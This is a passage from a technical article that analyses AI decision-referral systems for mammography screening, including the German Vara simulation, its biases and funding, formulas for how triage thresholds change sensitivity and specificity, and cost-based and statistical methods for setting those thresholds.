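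That is a fair answer for a tool that helps one reader, but the gain doesn't carry over to the programme. Suppose reader A uses decision referral and reader B reads every exam unaided. The data include only cancers that at least one of them had found, so B had already found every cancer that A missed. When the safety net catches one of those cancers, the exam was going to the conference anyway. But normal triage can lose a cancer that only A had found.

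On these data, the programme can find the same number of cancers or fewer, but not more. Of the 18 cancers per 100,000 women that normal triage would close, A alone would have found about 2 if the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the readers'. The loss would be greater if cancers that are hard for the AI are also hard for people.

If both readers used the system, all 18 would be missed. The programme's measured sensitivity would drop from 100 percent to about 97 percent, even if the AI had flagged dozens of cancers that both readers overlooked, because the data do not include those cancers. Leibig and colleagues calculate that two readers using the system could save more than half of all readings, but they say research on this arrangement should include interval cancers. Bunk (2022), in *Can an AI-based decision referral approach improve the overall sensitivity*, used a dataset with 2,396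 of them.

The missing cancers also make the standalone AI look worse than it is, because the simulation counts cancers that radiologists found and the AI missed, but not cancers that the AI found and radiologists missed. In their review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) judged two other studies that counted only screen-detected cancers to be at high risk of bias for this part of their design. The review doesn't include the German simulation.

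The choice of normal exams is also a problem, because the researchers left out women who had no normal follow-up exam within four and a half years. They consider this a generous period, but acknowledge that it may exclude women who had their last screening at 69 and women who stopped attending. Sossavi and colleagues rated patient selection as having a high risk of bias because the study excluded a sizeable share of routine exams.

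Sossavi and colleagues nevertheless included the simulation in a meta-analysis that compares AI with double reading. They list about 30 detected cancers per 1,000 exams for it, a rate that reflects the extra cancers in the test set. They also list recall rates of 8.53 percent with AI and 9.32 percent without, but these are the shares of exams that one reader would have called suspicious, before any conference had reviewed them. In the pooled results, the methods that triage exams by AI score reduced recalls by 11 percent. That estimate includes the German simulation, which did not measure recalls.

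A later simulation, also funded by Vara, compared decision referral with the whole programme. Fisches, in *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes*, used a newer version of the software and about 1.66 million German exams. Applied to the whole programme, decision referral detected 6.85 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with the programme's own 6.32, and recalled 3.55 women per 100, compared with 4.11. The simulated detection rate can exceed the programme's own only if the simulation also credits the AI with cancers that the readers missed.

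### Verdicts that no reader saw

The simulation lets every confident AI call stand, which matches how a fully automated system would work. For a system that only advises, this assumes that the radiologist accepts every normal tag and every safety-net alert.

Constance Lehman, a Harvard radiology professor who was not involved in the study, called this "a huge assumption" and not a reasonable one in Science Friday's *An AI Partnership May Improve Breast Cancer Screenings* (2022). She based her view on experience with computer-aided detection, earlier software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Simulated studies had shown that it helped radiologists, but she found no improvement when she studied its use in community practice. She was enthusiastic about sorting exams by AI and wanted a prospective study to show how radiologists respond to it.

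Leibig and colleagues point out that their simulation already includes the AI's mistakes. It counts every cancer in a wrongly tagged exam as missed and every false alert as a false alarm, so a radiologist who corrected some of these mistakes would do better than the simulation. They acknowledge that a radiologist can also overrule the AI when it is right, and they call for training and monitoring.

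Normal tags are far more often right than wrong. In 100,000 women, about 62,500 cancer-free exams and 18 exams with cancer would be tagged normal. A radiologist who overruled 1 percent of these tags at random would add about 625 false alarms and probably catch none of the cancers. Overruling improves the results only if the radiologist is very good at picking out the few wrong tags. Thilo Töllner, who heads a German screening centre and had used the software for two years, told Kiros that he sometimes disagreed with a normal tag, but that mostly "you just have to press enter."

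The simulation also assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining exams as they did originally, but cancer is more likely in an exam without a normal tag. With the main setting, about 97 percent of the cancers would be among the 37 percent of exams without the tag, so nearly 16 in 1,000 of those women would have cancer, compared with 6 in 1,000 of all women screened. Radiologists who know this may call more of these exams suspicious, which could raise sensitivity and lower specificity. They would also no longer read the easy exams, and these data don't show whether they would read the others more carefully or tire sooner.

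Co-author Katja Pinker-Domenig of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center described decision referral as an extension of radiologists seeking advice from colleagues, according to AuntMinnieEurope. The comparison fits the product better than it fits the simulation, in which either the AI or the radiologist decides each exam without input from the other. The simulated AI replaced the radiologist for the 63 percent of normal exams it closed, although the journal also ran a commentary by Taylor-Phillips and Freeman titled "Artificial intelligence to complement rather than replace radiologists in breast screening" (Medical Xpress, *AI assistance may improve accuracy of breast cancer screening*, 2022).

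### Vara's role

Four of the six authors, including Leibig, list Vara as an affiliation. Moritz Brehmer, one of the four, also worked at University Hospital Essen. Vara helped collect, manage and analyse the data for developing the AI, and helped prepare the manuscript. The authors not employed by Vara controlled the data and made the final decision to submit the paper. Medical Xpress described Leibig as a researcher at the Essen hospital, which obscured the connection to Vara.

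Vara has an obvious interest in a good result, and it publicizes the best numbers. Its website's summary of the study by Leibig and colleagues mentions gains in sensitivity of up to 7.2 percentage points and a setting that triages over 70 percent of the workload, but no single setting achieved both. The 7.2-point gain came from the internal test set, at a setting that tagged only 42.1 percent of exams as normal. That setting also lowered specificity by 3.5 points, which the summary does not mention.

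The researchers published the evaluation code and the data needed to reproduce the figures and tables, so anyone can recalculate the accuracy results. They did not release the code for processing the images and building the model, because it is part of Vara's commercial system. With the published material alone, other groups cannot rebuild the network or run it on their own mammograms.

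## Why the combination can beat both the radiologist and the AI

The AI in the German simulation was less accurate than the average radiologist, yet combining the two raised both sensitivity and specificity above the radiologist's own. This is possible because decision referral sends the exams the AI is unsure about to the radiologist, which removes most of the AI's mistakes. The AI only has to be more accurate than the radiologist on the exams it keeps. Its AUROC on those exams at the external sites was 0.982, compared with 0.951 on all exams.

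As with the Dutch model, we have to compare the higher figure with the number of mistakes the reader made on the same exams. We can estimate that number from the published results.

### Sensitivity and specificity as sums over three bands

Let band 1 be the exams that normal triage closes, band 2 the referred band and band 3 the exams that the safety net flags. Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the shares of all cancers in each band, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ for the shares of all cancer-free exams. The reader's sensitivity within each band is s₁, s₂ or s₃, and the reader's specificity is t₁, t₂ or t₃. A reader working alone then has

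sensitivity = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₃s₃

specificity = n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + n₃t₃

With decision referral, the AI's verdict replaces the reader's in bands 1 and 3. The AI calls everything in band 1 normal, so it misses every cancer there and clears every healthy woman. It calls everything in band 3 suspicious, so it finds every cancer there and raises a false alarm for every healthy woman. The sums become

sensitivity = c₂s₂ + c₃

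specificity = n₁ + n₂t₂

Subtracting the reader's sums gives the effect of adding the AI:

change in sensitivity = c₃(1 − s₃) − c₁s₁

change in specificity = n₁(1 − t₁) − n₃t₃

Referred exams don't affect the comparison with the radiologist alone, because the same reader gives the same verdicts on them. Normal triage can close exams with cancers that the reader would have found, and the safety net can flag cancers that the reader would have missed. Sensitivity rises if the second group is larger. Specificity rises if normal triage removes more of the reader's false alarms than the safety net adds.

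### The external result per 100 exams

The following figures are a reconstruction, based on the assumption that the thresholds performed the same at the external sites as on the validation data, where 3 in 100 cancers scored below the lower threshold and 2 in 100 normal exams scored above the upper one.

Of 100 healthy women, normal triage closes the exams of 63, the safety net flags 2, and the radiologist reads the other 35. The radiologist alone raises 6.6 false alarms, and the combination raises 5.7. Of those 5.7, 2.0 come from the AI's flags and 3.7 from the radiologist's reading of the referred exams. The radiologist working alone must therefore have raised 2.9 false alarms (6.6 − 3.7) on the 65 exams that the AI now decides.

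Of every 100 cancers, the reader alone misses 12.8 and the combination misses 10.2. About 3 of those 10.2 are in exams the AI labels normal, and the other 7.2 are in exams it refers to the reader. The reader working alone would also miss those 7.2, so the reader's remaining 5.6 misses are in exams the AI would decide. The combination misses fewer cancers because the AI misses about 3 in those exams instead of 5.6.

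The same subtraction works for the standalone AI, whose single threshold lies between the other two.

| | Exams the AI keeps | Referred band | All exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's misses per 100 cancers | 5.6 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Standalone AI's misses per 100 cancers | 3.0 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| Reader's false alarms per 100 normal exams | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Standalone AI's false alarms per 100 normal exams | 2.0 | 6.7 | 8.7 |

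The AI makes about four-fifths of its misses and three-quarters of its false alarms on the referred exams, where the reader does better. Decision referral uses the AI's decisions in the left column and the reader's in the middle column.

The thresholds probably didn't carry over exactly. Leibig and colleagues set the standalone threshold to find 86 percent of the cancers, but it found 84.6 percent at the external sites, which suggests that scores ran slightly lower there. Normal triage may therefore have missed more than 3 cancers. If it missed 4, the reader would have missed 6.2 in the referred band and 6.6 elsewhere. The AI's 4 misses would still be 2.6 fewer than the reader's 6.6, because that gap is the measured difference in sensitivity.

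The split of cancers between the referred band and the safety net is less certain. Leibig and colleagues report that cancer was about as common among referred exams as in the whole population, which would put about 35 of every 100 cancers in the referred band and 62 above the upper threshold. A simple model gives nearly the same answer. If the scores of cancers and normal exams follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.951 puts 61 percent of the cancers above a threshold that 2 percent of normal exams exceed.

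With 35 cancers in the band, the AI finds about 95 percent of the cancers in the exams it keeps, while the reader would have found 91 percent. Within the band, the reader finds 79 percent and the AI would have found 65 percent.

### Why neither half works alone

Without the safety net, c₃ and n₃ are zero, so the change in sensitivity is −c₁s₁. Sensitivity therefore can't improve, and specificity can't get worse. Without normal triage, c₁ and n₁ are zero, so sensitivity can't get worse and specificity can't improve.

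We can estimate each half separately from the simulation's published settings. In the formulas, the two thresholds contribute independently, so moving the lower one should change sensitivity by the same amount wherever the upper one is. This held at the external sites, where moving from NT@0.97 to NT@0.99, which closes fewer exams, added 1.2 points of sensitivity at all four safety-net settings.

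The reader had therefore found 1.2 of every 100 cancers among the exams between those two lower thresholds. About 1 more cancer in 100 scores below even the stricter threshold, and the reader may have found some of those too. Normal triage at the main setting thus costs between 1.2 and 2.2 points of sensitivity, and the safety net must add between 3.8 and 4.8. Applying the same method to specificity gives these ranges:

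| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Reader with normal triage only | 85.0–86.0% | 95.0–96.0% |
| Reader with safety net only | 91.0–92.0% | 91.7–92.7% |
| Reader with both | 89.8% | 94.3% |

American data show a larger loss from normal triage. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's cancer risk over the next year, to 114,229 past screening exams from one institution. The women had 864 cancers diagnosed within a year. The lowest-scoring 75 percent of exams included 223 of these cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141 and missed 82. Closing those exams would have lowered sensitivity from 83 to 67 percent and the number of women recalled without cancer from 9,176 to 3,373.

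A safety net could not have made up for that loss. Radiologists had missed only 66 cancers among the remaining exams, so even if the safety net had flagged them all, the programme would have found 75 fewer cancers than radiologists alone. A lower threshold closed 36 percent of exams and lost 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers among the exams that remained, so a safety net would have had to catch about a quarter of those to break even. Mirai used only two-dimensional images, whereas the radiologists sometimes also had three-dimensional ones, so another model might lose fewer cancers.

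Normal triage ahead of two readers has the same drawback, though the loss can be small. In the Norwegian data, closing the exams with scores from 1 to 5 reduced the share of women recalled from 3.2 to 2.6 percent and the share with a detected cancer from 0.61 to 0.60 percent, according to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*.

### Comparing the AI and the reader at each score

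The formulas treat each band as a whole, but the same comparison is possible at every score. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, did this with CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC uses the score from an existing AI system to choose between that system's verdict and a clinician's.

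The method needs past exams with three items each: the AI's score, the clinician's verdict and the true outcome. From these it estimates how scores are distributed among the cancers the clinicians found, the cancers they missed, the healthy women they cleared and the healthy women they flagged. The user chooses a weight w for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − w for specificity. At a score where the AI says "suspicious", the AI has the advantage if

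w × (share of cancers at this score that clinicians miss) > (1 − w) × (share of normal exams at this score that clinicians clear)

where both shares are out of all cancers and all normal exams. At a score where the AI says "normal", the comparison is between the clinicians' false alarms and the cancers they find. CoDoC refers an exam wherever the clinician has the advantage.

In a test on 25,856 British women, the first reader had a sensitivity of 62.7 percent and a specificity of 92.8 percent. The AI alone was slightly better on both, at 64.9 and 93.9 percent. One CoDoC setting reached 64.4 and 96.5 percent with a radiologist reading about 15 percent of exams. Another reached 72.6 and 91.8 percent, finding many more cancers than either the reader or the AI but raising more false alarms. The sensitivities are low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including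 those that readers had missed. The German simulation counted only cancers that screening had detected, but the gain here doesn't depend on that restriction.

In an American dataset, a different AI system had a sensitivity of 86.7 percent and a specificity of 70.0 percent, compared with 96.7 and 84.5 percent for the radiologists. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity and raised specificity to 90.9 percent, with radiologists reading about half the exams. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so the equal sensitivities are weak evidence that CoDoC and the radiologists detect cancer equally well. The specificity estimate is based on about 7,000 exams, and the gain shows that an AI with poor overall specificity can still clear healthy women whom a radiologist would have recalled.

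### When the AI and the reader miss the same cancers

Under the sensitivity formula, the combination catches more cancers than the reader alone only if the reader misses some of the cancers that the AI scores highest. Suppose the 12.8 cancers a reader misses were the ones the AI scored lowest. Normal triage would close 3 of them, the reader would miss the other 9.8 in the referred band, and the safety net would catch none of them. The combination would then miss 12.8 cancers, the same number as the reader alone.

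If the reader's misses were unrelated to the AI's score, the safety net would recover about 7.9 cancers (12.8 percent of 62) and normal triage would lose 2.6, for a gain of 5.3 points. The measured gain was about half that, 2.6 points, so many of the cancers that are hard for the radiologist are also hard for the AI. The estimates for normal triage also suggest this. A reader with the usual detection rate would find about 16 of the 18 cancers in the exams that normal triage closes per 100,000 women, but the published settings imply only 7 to 13. In the American data, radiologists had missed 37 percent of the cancers in the exams Mirai closed at the higher threshold and 10 percent of the other cancers.

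*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), a theoretical paper, proves that a person using an algorithm can outperform both the person alone and the algorithm alone, even when both do worse on the same kind of case. In one example, the error is 0.75 for the person, 0.5 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the two together. The German data show the same kind of overlap, since the radiologist and the AI both do worse on the referred exams.

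*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves stricter limits for a model in which a person and an AI both judge every case and a rule merges their verdicts by confidence. If both are right 80 percent of the time, merging can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8, and this limit falls as accuracy rises. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that, on forecasting questions, current models' errors overlapped too much with people's, and that prompting the models to err differently helped little. Neither result applies directly to decision referral, which gives each exam to one judge instead of merging two opinions.

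Direct comparisons of missed cancers on mammograms are few and small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 cancers that Lunit's software missed and 11 that human readers missed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the software missed and 21 mm for those the readers missed. A safety net that catches large tumours readers overlooked would be valuable, but these 26 cancers were chosen because the AI and the readers disagreed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur in screening.

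In Australia, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, had experts review the earlier mammograms of 729 women with cancer. The experts judged that two readers had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of the cases. Two AI models detected most of these missed cancers, but their sensitivities, 83.0 and 79.8 percent, were lower than the 89.5 and 87.3 percent they reached on cancers that screening had properly detected. The models also did worse where two experts disagreed about the location of the tumour, so the cancers that were hard for people were also harder for the AI.

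### When one of them is better everywhere

The gain also disappears if the AI is no better than the reader on the exams it keeps. In the German figures, the safety net added 3.8 to 4.8 cancers per 100, so sensitivity would fall below the reader's only if normal triage lost more than that. At the setting with the loosest lower threshold and the strictest upper one, the losses and gains roughly cancelled out. Sensitivity at the external sites was 0.4 points below the reader's, a difference that could be due to chance, although specificity was 2.5 points higher.

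The opposite problem arises when the AI is better on every exam, because a referral then replaces the AI's verdict with a worse one. Dvijotham and colleagues found this in tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, Bangladesh, where they tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays. CoDoC improved on three of them but not on the two strongest, which were clearly better than the radiologists without any referral.

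To check whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers allowed up to ten referral bands and tuned them on the test data, which makes the result look better than it would on new data. Even so, the best rule was barely better than either of those two systems alone. A referral rule that uses only the AI's score can't help if the radiologist has no advantage over the AI at any score.

In the German data, radiologists still had an advantage over the AI on the exams it referred, but a stronger AI would shrink that advantage. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same limit for AI that advises people, where the combination outperforms both the person and the AI only while the AI is good enough to help but not yet good enough to replace the person. This range narrows as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's.

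### When readers change how they read

The referred band drops out of the formulas only if s₂ and t₂ stay the same, that is, if radiologists read the referred exams as they did before. In the reconstruction, the reader misses 7.2 of about 35 cancers in the band. The gain in sensitivity disappears if that number rises to 9.8, which would lower sensitivity within the band from 79 to 72 percent. The gain in specificity disappears if the reader's false alarms in the band rise from 3.7 to 4.6 per 100 healthy women screened.

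The formulas also share the simulation's assumption that the AI's decision is final in the other two bands. Researchers who study such systems often prefer this to showing a person the AI's opinion. According to *Who Should Predict?* (2023), earlier work found that people given an AI's second opinion relied on it too much when it was wrong, and that such teams rarely did better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

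## How the two thresholds are chosen

Whoever sets the two thresholds has to decide how many missed cancers and false alarms to accept in return for reducing radiologists' reading. Developers have done this in several ways, including searching a grid of settings and assigning a numerical penalty to a missed cancer.

### The German search

Leibig and colleagues chose both thresholds on the validation data, the lower one to reach a target sensitivity and the upper one to reach a target specificity. A higher sensitivity target (the number after NT) lowers the lower threshold, so the AI closes fewer exams. A higher specificity target (the number after SN) raises the upper threshold, so the AI flags fewer exams.

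The two measures match the only mistakes the thresholds can cause, which are missed cancers among the exams the AI closes and false alarms among those it flags.

The researchers calculated the combined result for each pair of thresholds and looked for the pair that raised sensitivity most without lowering specificity below the radiologist's. Their published grid combines four lower thresholds with four upper ones. On the validation data the best pair was NT@0.97+SN@0.98, which raised sensitivity by 3.6 percentage points and specificity by 0.4.

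The lower threshold depends on few exams. The validation set was about as large as the internal test set, so it probably also had about 1,670 cancers, of which 3 percent, or about 50, would fall below the threshold. With so few, the true share of cancers below the threshold could easily be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.8 percent. The upper threshold is more certain because about 20,000 normal exams determine it.

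### Moving one threshold at a time

At the two external sites, the radiologist alone had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 93.4 percent. These are seven of the sixteen settings there:

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Triaging performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower threshold moves** | | | |
| NT@0.95+SN@0.98 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| NT@0.97+SN@0.98 | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
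| NT@0.98+SN@0.98 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 53.1% |
| NT@0.99+SN@0.98 | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |
| **Upper threshold moves** | | | |
| NT@0.97+SN@0.99 | 88.4% | 95.0% | 63.0% |
| NT@0.97+SN@0.97 | 90.6% | 93.7% | 63.0% |
| NT@0.97+SN@0.95 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |

Going from NT@0.95 to NT@0.99 raises sensitivity by 2.7 points, but the share of normal exams the AI closes drops from 73.8 to 44.5 percent. Specificity also falls, because radiologists read more healthy women's exams and call some of them suspicious. The step from NT@0.95 to NT@0.97 adds 1.5 points of sensitivity, while the step from NT@0.98 to NT@0.99 adds only 0.3 for almost as much extra reading.

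The upper threshold doesn't affect triaging performance because it only determines what happens to exams with high scores. Going from SN@0.99 to SN@0.95 raises sensitivity by 3.7 points and lowers specificity by 2.9. If the thresholds behaved as they did on the validation data, the software flagged exams from 4 more of every 100 healthy women. Specificity fell by less than 4 points because the radiologist had already called about a quarter of those exams suspicious.

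Two settings in the table, NT@0.97+SN@0.97 and NT@0.98+SN@0.98, have the same specificity and differ by 0.1 points in sensitivity. The second leaves radiologists with about 9,800 more exams per 100,000 women. The search criterion would still have chosen it on the external data, because the criterion does not include reading time.

### A cost for each kind of mistake

One way to include reading time is to give every outcome a cost. Take all exams with a certain score, and let p be the share of them that show cancer. A missed cancer costs M, a false alarm costs F and a reading costs r, all in the same unit. On these exams, the radiologist has a sensitivity of s and a specificity of q. The expected cost per exam is

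close: pM

flag: (1 − p)F

refer: r + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)(1 − q)F

The system should close the exam if the first cost is below the third. Subtracting p(1 − s)M from both sides turns this into

p·s·M < (1 − p)(1 − q)F + r

On the left is the expected loss from cancers that the radiologist would have found. On the right are the false alarms that the radiologist would have raised, plus the cost of reading. In the same way, the system should flag the exam if

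(1 − p)·q·F < p(1 − s)M + r

Here the left side is the harm of alarming healthy women whom the radiologist would have cleared, and the right side is the benefit of finding cancers the radiologist would have missed, plus the reading work saved.

Suppose a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 100, F = 1), reading an exam is a fiftieth as bad as a false alarm (r = 0.02), and the radiologist finds 75 percent of the cancers (s = 0.75) and clears 90 percent of the healthy women (q = 0.9). The system should then close exams with a cancer probability below (0.1 + 0.02) / (75 + 0.1), or about 0.16 percent, and flag those above (0.9 − 0.02) / (25 + 0.9), or about 3.4 percent.

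| Cost of a missed cancer (M) | Close below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 0.16% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Doubling M roughly halves both thresholds, so the range of scores referred to radiologists moves down. The lower threshold also drops, from 0.16 to 0.04 percent, if the radiologist clears 99 percent of healthy women with low scores instead of 90 percent, because closing those exams without a radiologist then saves the reading but prevents few false alarms.

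We can apply the same reasoning to the German grid without knowing p, s or q, because the published results show what each step gains and loses. The figures below are for 100,000 women with 600 screen-detected cancers, and r is again 0.02. A step is worth taking when M is above the value in the last column.

| Step | Extra cancers found | Extra false alarms | Extra exams read | Worthwhile if M exceeds |
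|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT@0.95 to NT@0.97 | 9 | 890 | 10,700 | 120 |
| NT@0.97 to NT@0.98 | 5 | 600 | 9,800 | 150 |
| NT@0.98 to NT@0.99 | 2 | 400 | 8,500 | 320 |
| SN@0.99 to SN@0.98 | 8 | 690 | −1,000 | 80 |
| SN@0.98 to SN@0.97 | 5 | 600 | −1,000 | 120 |
| SN@0.97 to SN@0.95 | 9 | 1,590 | −2,000 | 170 |

These values are rough because the published percentages have only one decimal place. Still, NT@0.97 is the best of the four lower thresholds if M is between about 120 and 150, and SN@0.98 is the best upper one if M is between about 80 and 120. Leibig and colleagues did not assign a weight to a missed cancer, but their choice amounts to treating one as about 120 times as bad as a false alarm.

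In their simulation, a false alarm leads only to a review at the consensus conference. When a flag leads straight to recall, as in the Dutch simulation, F is larger, so the same M carries less weight relative to it.

### Expected utility and the price of a missed cancer

Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, used radiologists' existing practice to estimate how heavily to weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. Four of the five researchers were at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. They studied normal triage without a safety net. In a simulation, this approach can only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so those two measures alone aren't enough to determine whether it helps.

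Their solution is a single measure,

sensitivity − (1 − π) / (πU) × false-alarm rate

where π is the share of women with cancer and U is the relative utility. U compares the benefit of finding a cancer instead of missing it with the benefit of clearing a healthy woman instead of recalling her. It plays the same role as M/F in the cost rule.

To estimate U, the researchers assumed that experienced radiologists already recall about the right number of women. The slope of their receiver operating characteristic curve at that recall rate then shows how many extra false alarms they accept to detect one more cancer. Data from a large American trial had given a U of 162. Fan and colleagues estimated a U of 111 for European double reading, using published recall and detection rates. The lower figure is consistent with European programmes recalling fewer women.

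On the German grid, a value of 111 would favour NT@0.95+SN@0.98, which closes 73.8 percent of normal exams, and a value of 162 would favour NT@0.98+SN@0.97, which closes 53.1 percent. Both values come from what radiologists do today, so if a programme currently recalls too many women, its thresholds would reflect that.

Fan and colleagues applied the measure to 26,540 American mammograms, each read by one radiologist:

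| Exams closed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Utility measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 93.5% | 0.850 |
| 10% | 90.1% | 93.9% | 0.849 |
| 20% | 89.5% | 94.3% | 0.847 |
| 30% | 88.0% | 94.8% | 0.835 |
| 50% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 0.793 |

The threshold that the system's developers had picked closed 19.3 percent of the exams and gave a measure of 0.851, too close to 0.850 to count as an improvement. Closing half of the exams clearly made the result worse. The measure does not include reading time, so a programme that is short of radiologists could still accept a small loss.

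Fan and colleagues also used the Norwegian data and found a drop in utility at every threshold. They say the three thresholds close 30, 50 and 70 percent of exams. But the detection rates they list for the first and last thresholds, 0.60 and 0.53 percent, match the Norwegian results for closing exams with scores of 1 to 5 and for reading only exams with a score of 10. Those settings close about half and about nine-tenths of exams. The drop in utility therefore appears to come with a larger cut in reading than they state.

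### Why a balanced threshold closes too much

Many developers use Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This choice implicitly sets how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. With 99,200 healthy women and 600 with cancer, a missed cancer counts as much as about 165 false alarms.

That trade-off is close to the American estimate. But the Youden index counts every healthy woman the software clears as a benefit, including the great majority whom a radiologist would have cleared anyway. In the data of Bernstein and colleagues, the Youden threshold is a Mirai score of 0.20, at which the software missed 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. It closed the exams of 84,997 healthy women, but radiologists had recalled only 5,803 of them, so it avoided about 41 false alarms for each of those missed cancers.

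Bernstein and colleagues propose counting only the cancers that a radiologist would have found. They divide that number by the number of closed exams and call the result the net false omission rate. They then subtract extra cancers that radiologists might find among the remaining exams, since they would have fewer to read and cancer would be more common among them. How many extra cancers to expect is unknown, so the researchers tried four assumptions. For each one, this is the highest threshold in their table that causes no net loss of cancers:

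| Share of previously missed cancers that radiologists now find | Mirai threshold | Exams closed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.05 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.09 | 53% |

The assumption alone raises the workload saving from a fifth to a half. If the radiologists do not improve, the cost rule is stricter than all four. Raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.03 would miss 9 cancers that radiologists had caught, avoid 752 false alarms and save about 12,800 readings. This change is worthwhile only if M is below about 110. If M is 162, the system should close no more than about 10 percent of the exams.

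### Learning the thresholds from past exams

The CoDoC system, which compares the AI with the clinician at each score, also produces a lower and an upper threshold. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) write in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC doesn't need access to the images and that a few hundred past exams are typically enough to train it.

Dvijotham and colleagues designed CoDoC partly to fix a weakness in the German search. In a small dataset, many pairs of thresholds can give the same result. For example, if no exam on which the AI and the radiologist disagreed scored between 0.03 and 0.08, every value in that range looks equally good as the lower threshold, but the choice could matter a great deal on new exams.

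CoDoC avoids such ties by smoothing. It replaces each past exam with a small bell curve centred on the exam's score and adds up the curves, a technique called kernel density estimation. The estimated advantage of the AI over the clinician then changes gradually along the scale and crosses zero at specific scores, which become the thresholds. The researchers chose the width of the curves using exams they had held back.

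Smoothing made almost no difference when there was plenty of data. CoDoC and the German search gave nearly identical results on the British mammograms, which had 1,198 cancers for tuning. On an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning, CoDoC did better on new exams. The German validation set was probably large enough for the simpler method.

The weight w that CoDoC places on sensitivity can be converted into M, the number of false positives that count as much as one missed cancer. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, an M of 100 corresponds to a w of about 0.38, and equal weights (w = 0.5) correspond to an M of about 166. A programme that picks equal weights because they sound balanced has therefore chosen a fairly high M.

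The British results include a comparison of CoDoC with the whole double-reading process, including arbitration. When CoDoC referred uncertain exams to two readers, specificity was 96.9 percent, against 96.1 percent for double reading alone, and sensitivity was 68.3 percent, against 67.6 percent. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per exam. Dvijotham and Cemgil put the reduction in false positives at 25 percent, although the two specificities imply about 20 percent. A second setting, which put more weight on finding cancers, had a sensitivity of 71.0 percent and a specificity of 95.1 percent. These results come from past exams, and no radiologist worked with the system.

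### Cut-offs that miss no cancer

A programme might refuse to trade missed cancers for other benefits and ask for a lower threshold that misses none. Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, looked for such a threshold at NYU Langone Health in New York. They ranked 19,684 past exams by AI score and placed the cut-off at the lowest-scoring exam with cancer. Closing the 43.8 percent of exams that scored below it would have avoided 31.7 percent of the unnecessary recalls without missing a cancer.

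The test set contained 128 breasts with cancer. If a fixed threshold misses a true share m of cancers, the chance that it misses none of n cancers is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when m ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Missing none of 128 cancers is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.3 percent, or about 14 missed cancers in 100,000 women with 600 cancers.

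The same limit holds when the researchers place the threshold at the lowest-scoring cancer, as they did here. This guarantees zero misses among the exams used to set the threshold, but on new exams it should miss an average of 1 in 129 cancers, or about 0.8 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a threshold misses less than 1 percent of cancers, a test needs about 300 cancers and no misses. To show that it misses less than 0.5 percent, the test needs about 600 cancers and no misses.

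A larger test set also tends to lower the cut-off, since it is more likely to contain a cancer with an unusually low score. The AI then closes a smaller share of exams, and a single odd or mislabelled exam can determine the cut-off for the whole programme.

Park and colleagues tried a stricter version in practice. The lowest-scoring cancerous breast in their test set was at about the 35th percentile, and they set the cut-off one percentile lower as a safety margin. Between August 2022 and April 2023, radiologists at 18 sites read 40,603 exams with the system, which marked breasts below the cut-off as green. In about a third of the exams, both breasts were green.

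The radiologists still read every exam, and they recalled 1,090 women whose breasts were both green. Four of these women had cancer. The researchers report this as a false-negative rate of 0.37 percent, but that is the share of the 1,090 women who had cancer, not the share of all cancers that the cut-off missed. If cancer was as common as in the test set, the 40,603 exams included about 260 cancers. The four make up 1.5 percent of those, which is within the 2.3 percent limit. Any cancers in green exams that the radiologists did not recall would raise that share.

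### Certified dismissal

In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) used the Clopper–Pearson method to set an upper limit on the cancer rate among the closed exams. The limit is the highest rate still compatible with the observed count at 99 percent confidence. They counted each exam once, because several images of the same woman are not independent evidence.

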